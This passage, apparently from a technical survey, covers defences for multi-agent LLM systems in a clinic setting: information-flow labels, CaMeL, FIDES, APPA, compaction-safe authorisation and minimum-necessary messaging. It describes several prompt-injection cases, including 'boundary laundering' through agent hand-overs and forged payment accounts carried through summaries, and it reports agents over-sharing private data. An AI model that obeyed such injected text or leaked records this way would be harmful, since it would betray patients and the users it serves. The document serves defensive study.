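In both OpenAI's guide and the research designs, enforcement must not depend on the model behaving well. The guide distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that flags unclear cases, and warns against relying only on advisory checks to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically. It also suggests "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate and authorise access. The experiment by Safin and colleagues is a reason to treat a guardian agent's approval as advisory too. ToolFence has a similar weakness, because a language model decides whether to add missing permissions, and in the long attacks it sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

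The guide's main example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription it needs is about to lapse. The supplier and amount may be within its limits, so rules on arguments could easily allow the payment, but renewing the contract is a new commitment that nobody asked for. Muruaga's intent check is meant for such cases, but it works least well when, as here, the unwanted action is of the same type as the task. The guide recommends a separate approval for new commitments, which looks safer.

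The guide advises companies to test combinations such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside when they review an agent's tools. Muruaga's gateway and the Datalog monitor check for these combinations during the job, so they also cover sequences that the reviewers didn't try. The guide gives no measurements and doesn't specify how to trace an argument to its source, so a clinic couldn't build its gateway from the guide alone.

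The guide is more useful for running the system afterwards, which the research designs mostly don't cover. If an update gives a read-only tool write access, the new function should stay blocked until its owner has reviewed it. When the gateway blocks a job, staff should be able to see which limit applied and what would justify an exception. Otherwise, they may switch to a less controlled tool. The guide also treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. The clinic needs to be able to do both, because ending the booking agent's process may leave a valid token behind.

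## Tracking data as it moves between agents

A gateway can compare a recipient with the clinic's directory, but it cannot determine from a message's text which records were used to write it. The records agent has to read the diagnosis to write a referral. If the clinic controls only who may open the file, the agent can then repeat the diagnosis in any message it is allowed to send. To control sending separately from reading, the clinic has to track the data after the agent reads it. Information-flow control labels data when a program reads it, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks the label before anything is sent out or triggers an action.

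### How labels combine

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits such labels to Denning, who arranged them in a lattice in 1976. In a lattice, any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, written *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data may move only to places whose label is at least as strict as its own. A value derived from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so it carries all their restrictions.

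*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and when data from two sources is combined, only readers on both lists may read the result. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

Suppose the clinic's records agent summarises the patient's diagnosis together with an email from an unknown sender:

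| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Doctor, records agent | Yes |
| Email | Doctor, records agent, hospital's scheduling agent | No |
| Summary of both | Doctor, records agent | No |

Costa and colleagues define two rules that the clinic could apply. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything that went into it, so the summary may not go to the scheduling agent. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data determined it, so the agent may not use the summary to choose who receives anything. If the email gives a "new intake address", that address is still untrusted when the agent copies it from the summary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents' conversations, includes a similar case and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value the system treats as trusted.

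The summary keeps both restrictions even if it never mentions the diagnosis, because software cannot rule out that something the model read affected its wording.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

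1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every result with where the value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer becomes a tagged variable.
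4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policy functions that check the tags on the arguments and allow or refuse the call.

At the clinic, the program might read the hospital's reply, extract an appointment slot and book it. An instruction in the reply cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the reply arrived, but it can still corrupt a value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to it. Anyone who can write in the channel could supply a different address, and the program would use it unless a policy required a trusted recipient. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such policies before it runs, so the planning model can try to repair a bad plan before any tools are called.

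Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) found that the protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's words and added a step that emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The clinic would have the same problem if its coordinating agent pasted the text of a scanned letter into the booking agent's instructions.

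Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to another agent into two parts. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output. Everything else travels as named variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving planning model cannot see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among two to four sub-agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model:

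| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the separate agents used boundary laundering. The low rates probably understate the danger, since AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit hand-overs. The tests also ran without data policies, so they measure hijacked plans, not leaks through steps already in the plan.

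The larger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most failures occurred because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data. If the hospital unexpectedly asks for a recent ECG, a program with no branch for that request cannot fetch one.

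The interpreter also has a known flaw. If a program sets a variable only when some untrusted condition holds, the variable can keep a trusted tag even though its value reveals whether the condition held. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, and its guarantee applies only if the flaw doesn't let untrusted data into an instruction.

### FIDES hides only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step and see some results. FIDES labels the model's context (everything it has read so far). When a tool returns something with a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter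 label.

The design's labels can also record how much information an answer can carry. The booking agent could ask the quarantined model, "Does this reply offer a slot?", and accept only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so the clinic's policy might let the agent act on it but not on free text from the same email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. This result is partly due to the labelling, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A clinic would have to work out which fields outsiders can write to, and could miss one.

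The checks lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered some of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed many tools to act on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points. Better models won't remove all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

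FIDES blocks direct copying of restricted data but does not stop an observer from inferring information about it from the agent's choices. If the booking agent asks for an urgent slot only when the diagnosis is serious, the hospital can infer from the request that the diagnosis is serious. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such inferences because doing so would bar an agent that had read anything secret from almost all calls with visible effects.

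### Why labels spread

Joining labels can only add restrictions. Once the booking agent reads one email from the hospital, its context is untrusted for the rest of the job. If an agent reads two patients' files, only people allowed to see both can receive anything it writes afterwards. These restrictions accumulate until the agent can do nothing useful.

Data is harder to track through free text. An interpreter can follow a variable through a program, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the markers are lost once a value enters a model's conversation through a summary or other natural language. The safe response is to give everything the model writes the joined label of everything it has read, as FIDES does for its planning model. Siddiqui and colleagues, cited by Costa and colleagues, try to label more precisely by estimating which messages influenced an answer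 and regenerating it from those alone.

Planning can avoid some of the spread. In one of the FIDES tests, GPT-4o unnecessarily fetched a list of Slack channels when the user had already named the channel, and the list made its context untrusted. Prudentia, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can choose a plan that triggers fewer policy blocks. For example, the clinic's booking agent could do everything that requires a trusted context before it opens the hospital's email.

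### How APPA recovers from a block

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a label blocks an action, further reading cannot unblock it. The system therefore looks for another permitted way to proceed.

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it works out the label the context would have afterwards and tests the call against that label. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because the context is still clean when the call begins. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it. If a call fails a check, APPA lists the remedies the policy allows. The agent might complete a missing step, such as logging a clearance, or ask a designated authority to approve this exact call. It might also pass the data through approved software that removes names, or have an isolated sub-agent read the data.

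The isolated sub-agent starts with a copy of its parent's context and label. If it started with a clean label, an agent could escape its restrictions just by creating one. The parent decides the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list. It cannot allow free text. The booking agent could have a sub-agent read the hospital's email and return only a slot number and a deposit. APPA then discards the sub-agent's conversation, but this doesn't undo anything the sub-agent did to outside systems. An injected sub-agent can still return the wrong slot, because restricting the form of an answer limits how much it can convey but doesn't ensure that it is true.

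The researchers tested APPA on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks. They wrote the other, Bench-Corp, with 20 office jobs designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms. Half of the runs used a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in documents. The table combines both halves:

| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, unguarded | Attacks succeeded, unguarded | Tasks completed, APPA |
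|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.2% | 32.1% | 69.6% |
| AgentThreatBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.5% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentThreatBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.3% | 25.8% | 76.3% |
| Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.5% | 33.0% | 88.0% |
| Bench-Corp, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 35.5% | 89.5% |
| Bench-Corp, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.5% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

No attack succeeded in APPA's 1,320 runs. APPA lowered scores by 15 to 26 points on AgentThreatBench, but only slightly on a benchmark written by its own designers. The AgentThreatBench result is probably a better guide to how much APPA reduces task performance. Some of that drop is due to scoring, as three tasks often failed because a correct answer lacked an exact phrase.

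Recovery accounts for most of APPA's usefulness. With Luna on Bench-Corp, completion fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without isolated sub-agents and to 35.0% without the list of remedies, but still no attack succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two FIDES setups, which completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the policies tested left out rules the tasks depended on, such as exact recipients and the order of steps.

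The researchers left out AgentDojo because recent models resist its attacks even without a defence. Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 undefended office runs. A perfect score on AgentDojo with a current model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

### Who may lift a restriction

Like the Datalog rules, these label rules would block the clinic's own referral unless someone lifts a restriction. Declassification lets protected data reach more readers, and endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected decision.

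Exceptions can weaken the guarantee, but the clinic can make each one explicit and prevent any model that an attacker might have influenced from approving it. In APPA, as in Muruaga's gateway, an approval covers one exact call. It also leaves the labels unchanged, so the next message needs its own approval.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same idea to individual values. A model may propose a value from untrusted text, but the value stays untrusted until ordinary, trusted code checks it and releases it for one field of one action. A slot from the hospital's reply could then fill the slot field but not the recipient field. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the system let no unauthorised action through, and agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

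Short answers need the same care. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source, "is this draft approved for external release?" The reply is a single bit, but it can lead to a confidential file leaving the organisation. The clinic should accept that answer only from someone authorised to approve the release.

### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a long job produces more text than a model can read at once, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) examined how compaction affects systems such as Progent that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request.

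These systems treat the latest user message as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted a summary of the conversation as a user message. A system that derives its next policy from that message relies on text that a model wrote, partly from documents that an attacker may have written. Progent normally avoids this by setting its policy once per session. The researchers instead tested setting a new policy for each request, because agents with a fixed policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when each request got a new policy.

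In one experiment, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, lists a different account as plain data. After the context is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

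Better summaries would not solve this. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged plain data. Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. For any system that sees only text,

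*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

where the right-hand side measures how much the text differs statistically between the two cases. If the forgery is a perfect imitation, the difference is zero, and the system must accept forged records as often as real ones. It can do better only with information about who wrote what, which has to come from outside the text.

Their remedy gives the agent and the policy generator different inputs. The software attaches a code, much like a macaroon's signature, to each user message as it arrives and carries the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy generator receives either the user's complete messages in order or nothing. Without this completeness check, an attacker could drop a message such as "cancel that booking".

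In 40 attacked sessions, 7 of the attacker's actions succeeded when the policy came from the summary. None succeeded with the remedy, as long as the agent read the summary. With the remedy, agents completed up to 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction, but most of that loss came from working with a summary. The remedy cannot help if the user lets a document determine the action, for example by asking the agent to pay whichever account a notice gives.

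CaMeL was less exposed because it attaches authority to values rather than to the request. The attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking sessions after compaction.

### Memory and hand-overs

Memory extends the problem from one session to the next. Suppose a relative emails the clinic that the patient's records may go to an insurer, and the agent stores "records may go to the insurer". The stored memory omits the fact that the relative had no right to decide this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that found this "authority collapse" in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

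Summaries also lose restrictions that the user set. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, while extracting the constraints separately and pinning them kept most. An instruction such as "don't contact the patient's employer" should therefore be in the grant, where summarizing can't remove it.

Keeping labels on summaries lets the untrusted label spread again, because one untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old results with placeholders instead of rewriting them.

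Discarding a conversation may not remove its influence either, because model servers can keep intermediate results from text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit in which results kept from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text was gone. A clinic that relies on disposable sub-agents should ensure its server clears or restores this state too.

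When one agent hands work to another, the handoff needs to identify which words came from the user. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code passes a parent agent's prompt to its sub-agent as a user message, so a system that derives permissions from that message would treat the parent's words as the user's. They expect their fix to extend to sub-agents but have not yet measured it there.

Text that is harmless in one place can also become dangerous in the next. Santos-Grueiro's system lets an agent quote an untrusted log in a comment, where it is only evidence, but treats the quotation as untrusted input again if another agent reads it. The system tracks influence as well as copying. If a hospital's email leads the coordinating agent to start the messaging agent, the system treats that choice as untrusted, even though the messaging agent's name came from the clinic's own list.

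## Limiting what agents tell each other

Labels can keep the clinic's referral away from an insurer, but they don't determine how much data a permitted recipient should get. Suppose the booking agent is allowed to read the dates the patient can attend and write to the hospital's scheduling agent. If it sends the patient's whole calendar for the next three months, every check on reading and sending can pass, yet the scheduling agent receives far more information than the booking requires.

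### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the standard account of this problem, contextual integrity, in 2004. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. The patient's cardiac history may go from the records agent to the hospital's cardiologists for treatment. Sending the same history to the messaging agent, or sending it for marketing, would be a violation.

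An agent with legitimate access to data has to decide what to include every time it writes a message, and models often add background because it might be useful. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a real healthcare system whose appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but whose message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

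### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

To measure how common this is, El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task comes with 29 sensitive fields but needs only three. Any other field that appears in a message, in memory or in the final answer counts as a leak. The researchers ran the tasks on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once with a single agent and once with a coordinating agent and a worker.

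| Where the leak appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, two agents | 68.9% |

Final answers leaked less with two agents, but the system as a whole leaked more. In 41.7% of runs, sensitive data leaked inside the system but not in the final answer. An auditor who read only final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. In smaller tests of 100 tasks per model, agents also sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. Such data appeared in the logs even more often.

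A leak here means that an agent shared more than the task needed, usually with another agent in the same system, not that the system was breached. This still matters because each extra copy can end up in a log or with a compromised agent. Messages leaked about as often without any attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%).

Filtering the final answer doesn't prevent leaks in internal messages. On a separate set of tasks, a filter reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Asking the agents to respect privacy reduced internal leaks only to 29%. Software that masked message and memory fields considered unnecessary reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents had needed the masked data.

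Ngong and colleagues studied a single assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, contacts and files. In one of their 62 scenarios, the user asks it to tell her manager that she is sick, and the calendar returns her fertility appointments along with her meetings. Across seven models, 24% to 40% of final messages leaked something, but 82% to 94% of scenarios had a violation at some stage. Many violations began outside the agent, with a tool that returned too much or a user who volunteered too much, so narrower tools would have prevented some of them.

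Agents are under more pressure to disclose when they negotiate. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, gave groups of three to seven agents 200 tasks, such as agreeing on how to share the cost of a power line, in which each agent's private information affected the outcome. The table gives the share of private items that agents revealed, including hints:

| Model | Not told what was private | Told what was private |
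|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Explicit instructions helped by only four to ten percentage points, and leaks accumulated over the rounds of a negotiation. The test does little to measure whether each disclosure suited its recipient. *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark, notes that MAGPIE attaches a fixed penalty to each private item regardless of who receives it, and that withholding these items is meant to block agreement. Few groups agreed, at most 13.5% with any model.

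*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still leak information. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent framework on 936 office tasks in October 2026. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's Agent Development Kit, with GPT-6 Astra at 36.9% or 45.0% depending on the framework. These rates are more useful for comparison than as estimates of everyday leakage, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. All 12 combinations completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not prevent leaks. Running each task five times raised the share that leaked at least once by 4 to 19 percentage points, so one run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will not leak.

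The agents were also much better at protecting data that looks sensitive. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A clinic's appointments include a lot of this less obviously sensitive data.

### Minimum-Necessary Communication

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, propose to take this decision away from the agent that writes the message. In Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), every message carries a contract, *c* = (*p*, *r*, *F*, ℓ, φ, μ), which an enforcement point checks. Suppose the booking agent has made the appointment and passes the details to the messaging agent:

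| Part of the contract | Clinic's value |
|---|---|
| Purpose, *p* | Tell the patient about the appointment |
| Recipient, *r* | The messaging agent |
| Fields, *F* | Date, time and place |
| Lifetime, ℓ | 24 hours |
| Onward destinations, φ | The patient's registered number; no logs |
| Memory, μ | 0 (do not store) |

The enforcement point checks the recipient, purpose, fields, channel and expiry before it releases a message. It checks them again when an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the message.

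Anything derived from the message inherits the contract and can only tighten it:

*F*′ ⊆ *F*, φ′ ⊆ φ, ℓ′ ≤ ℓ, μ′ ≤ μ

For example, the messaging agent can leave out the place, but it cannot add the insurer as a destination or keep the text for a week. This applies the narrowing rule for grants to what agents write. The rule works only where the clinic controls the channel. Once a message reaches the hospital, the lifetime and the ban on forwarding are requests that the hospital may ignore.

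The contract limits what a message may contain, and a second step chooses the message. The application's developers write a list *D* of possible messages for each situation. The software discards any that break the contract or are not enough for the recipient's task, then picks the one with the lowest estimated risk:

*d*\* = arg min *R*(*d*; *H*, *Z*), for the remaining *d* in *D*

Here *H* is what the system has already disclosed and *Z* is what everyone knows. If no message qualifies, a trusted broker can do the private part of the work and return only the result. If that isn't possible, the system sends nothing or asks the user.

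Suppose the clinic's patient attends a psychiatric day programme on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons. The hospital has sent its free cardiology slots, and the booking agent could answer in three ways:

| Message | What the hospital can infer |
|---|---|
| Full availability: "Not Tuesday or Thursday afternoons until March, because of the day programme" | The reason itself |
| Redacted summary: "Not Tuesday or Thursday afternoons until March" | A regular course of something, and probably which, if the hospital knows the programme's timetable |
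| One slot: "Monday 14 December, 09:20" | That the patient is free at that time |

All three are enough to book an appointment, so MNC picks the last. Redaction removes the word "programme" but leaves the pattern, which can be just as revealing. The booking agent needs only the dates, so it could give away the reason without knowing it.

MNC finds the minimum only among the messages on the list. If the developers had written just the first two, the software would have sent the redacted summary. They also have to supply the sufficiency test and the risk estimate, and mistakes in either affect the choice of message. Like hand-written permissions, a list of messages suits routine jobs better than arbitrary requests.

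Agents can reveal less by making details coarser. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 medical-booking searches in which software on the user's device asks a cloud model to find providers. Its system keeps names and account numbers on the device, drops whatever the search doesn't need, and generalises the rest. An exact address becomes a neighbourhood, a date becomes a week, and a symptom becomes a type of service. The device fills in the exact details after the cloud model replies. The system reduced leaks of profile data from 17.7% to zero and an attacker's re-identification rate from 64.3% to 23.1%.

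### How well MNC worked

A message can contain no forbidden word and still help someone guess a secret, so Xu and colleagues measure guessing directly. Let *S* be the secret, *Y* the public result, *T* the record of internal messages, tool calls, logs and memory, and *g* an attacker who guesses *S*. The excess attacker accuracy is

ΔAcc = Acc(*g*(*Y*, *T*, *Z*) = *S*) − Acc(*g*(*Y*, *Z*) = *S*)

If an attacker can correctly guess the type of illness 40% of the time from the appointment alone, and 70% of the time after also reading the agents' messages, the excess is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the 40% matters because a cardiology appointment reveals something about the illness regardless of what the agents write.

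The main test used MAGPIE's 200 scenarios with three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Xu and colleagues tried five kinds of attacker and reported results for the most successful.

| What the agents could send | Tasks completed | Excess attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Messages rewritten to remove private content | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
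| Short fixed receipts only | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC with a cumulative budget | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

Short receipts alone protected the secret as well as MNC did, so most of the gain in this test came from sending less, and the contract added little. The contract helps control how the text is used after it is sent. Xu and colleagues held the text constant and tried forbidden uses, such as forwarding it or reading it after it had expired. Rewriting alone allowed 99.9% of these uses, while MNC allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of the authorised messages. An ordinary enforcement point allowed only 0.8% of the forbidden uses, but in the main test it left the attacker an excess of 24.6 points.

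Surprisingly, agents completed more tasks when they could share less, perhaps because short, structured messages are easier for small models to use. If so, the benefit could disappear with stronger models. MNC has not been tested in a comparable way on current frontier models.

The test also favours short answers. Xu and colleagues wrote another 400 cases in which the recipient needs some evidence from private data, as the hospital's cardiologists do. Unrestricted agents completed 86.5% of these cases and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2% but completed only 68.4%. With the budget and the broker, exposure was 1.6% and completion was 80.4%, so a clinic that wants both low exposure and high completion would need a component it trusts with the whole file.

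In a smaller test on 50 AgentLeak scenarios, agents that wrote the permitted message themselves completed 64% of tasks and failed the rest because of formatting and copying mistakes. When ordinary software assembled the message from the authorised fields, they completed all 50. The clinic should likewise use software to fill in "Monday 14 December, 09:20" from the booking record.

### How harmless answers add up

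Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent doesn't publish its free slots and instead proposes them one at a time. The booking agent answers only yes or no, which looks like very little. Assume that 2% of the hospital's cardiology patients attend the day programme and always decline its afternoons, while other patients decline any given afternoon 30% of the time, independently. After *k* refusals of programme afternoons, the probability that this patient attends is

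0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3ᵏ)

| Refusals | Probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | |
| 1 | 6.4% | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 18.5% | 12.1 points |
| 3 | 43.0% | 24.6 points |
| 4 | 71.6% | 28.5 points |

Four "no" answers together make the programme the likely explanation, though none of them reveals it alone. A rule that checks each message separately would allow all four.

MNC's cumulative budget charges each message for the risk it adds to the history:

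Δ*R*(*d*) = max{0, *r̂*(*H* ⊕ *d*, *Z*) − *r̂*(*H*, *Z*)}

Here *r̂* is the estimated risk and *H* ⊕ *d* is the history with the new message added. The system blocks a message if its charge is too high or would push the total over a budget *B*. If the clinic uses the probability above as its risk estimate and sets *B* to 0.2, the charges for the first two refusals total 0.16. A third refusal would bring the total to 0.41, so the system blocks it and the booking agent has to do something else, such as name one slot that suits the patient.

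In a separate test, Xu and colleagues varied the budget, *B*. Raising *B* from 0.1 to 1.0 increased completed tasks from 42.1% to 56.7% and the attacker's excess from 1.2 to 4.8 points. Doubling *B* to 2.0 increased only the leakage. None of these settings reproduces the main test's result for MNC with a budget, so the trend is more useful than the exact values.

The budget depends on accurate risk estimates. Software that doesn't know the day programme's timetable would deduct almost nothing from the budget for the refusals. As with other shared limits, the clinic also has to keep one total across all its agents and sessions, in this case for each patient and outside organisation. A block can also suggest that there was something to protect. One of the attackers in the main test could see budget decisions and hand-overs to the broker, so the results partly account for this.

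### Computing on data without handing it over

The clinic and the hospital could also use secure multi-party computation to find a common date without showing each other their calendars. This technique lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs and learn nothing except that result and what it implies.

A sum shows how this can work. Three clinics have 12, 7 and 20 missed appointments and want only the total. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring hundreds, and gives one share to each clinic:

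| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (12) | 47 | 81 | 84 |
| Clinic B (7) | 30 | 55 | 22 |
| Clinic C (20) | 61 | 9 | 50 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 38 | 45 | 56 |

The clinics publish only the bottom row, which adds up to 139. Dropping the hundred gives 39, the correct total. Nobody can learn anything about a number from just one of its shares.

Similar protocols can compare two lists of dates, but the clinic should have them return only one common slot. If they returned every common slot, a dishonest hospital could claim to be free all the time and learn the patient's full availability, because the protocols hide the inputs without checking that they are true. The information revealed by the outputs also adds up over repeated runs, as it does with the refusals.

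Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that it cannot read. A clinic, for example, can encrypt its numbers and send them to another machine for processing, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. The main obstacle is speed. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a four-processor cloud machine. Trusted hardware, which shields a computation from the machine's owner, is usually much faster, but its users must trust the manufacturer.

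Both techniques suit fixed calculations such as sums and comparisons. They don't help the records agent write a referral, because its language model has to read the file.

### What AgentCrypt means by "privacy kept"

Karthikeyan and colleagues use encryption to limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake. Their system, AgentCrypt, has three levels:

| Level | What one agent sends another | Who can read it |
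|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain data | Anyone who receives it |
| 2 | Encrypted records | Holders of the key for that record |
| 3 | Encrypted results of a calculation | People entitled to every record that went into the result |

Levels 2 and 3 use identity-based encryption, in which a name or role, such as "cardiology department", serves as the public key. A key service gives the matching private key to whoever holds that role. At Level 2, the tool that fetches a record encrypts it before the agent receives it, so agents can pass the data along without being able to read it. At Level 3, the agent reads the plain data and a wrapper around the agent encrypts everything it sends. Approved functions, such as an average over many people, can follow a looser rule. Homomorphic encryption is optional, for data that even the agent must not read.

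The Level 3 rule also covers indirect disclosure. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. Either answer would reveal something about Charlie's salary. Because Charlie's record was used to produce the answer, the wrapper encrypts the answer so that Alice cannot read it.

AgentCrypt reports 84% task correctness, with privacy kept in all 914 scenarios. "Privacy kept" means that no unauthorised person could decrypt protected data, whether or not the agents did the job. In one example, an agent should send Aron's salary to Aron's manager but fetches Aaron's by mistake. Aron's manager receives a message that only Aaron's manager can decrypt, so the task fails but privacy counts as kept. In 12 scenarios based on real data thefts, the agents got none of the tasks right, but privacy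 still counted as kept because the stolen data was encrypted.

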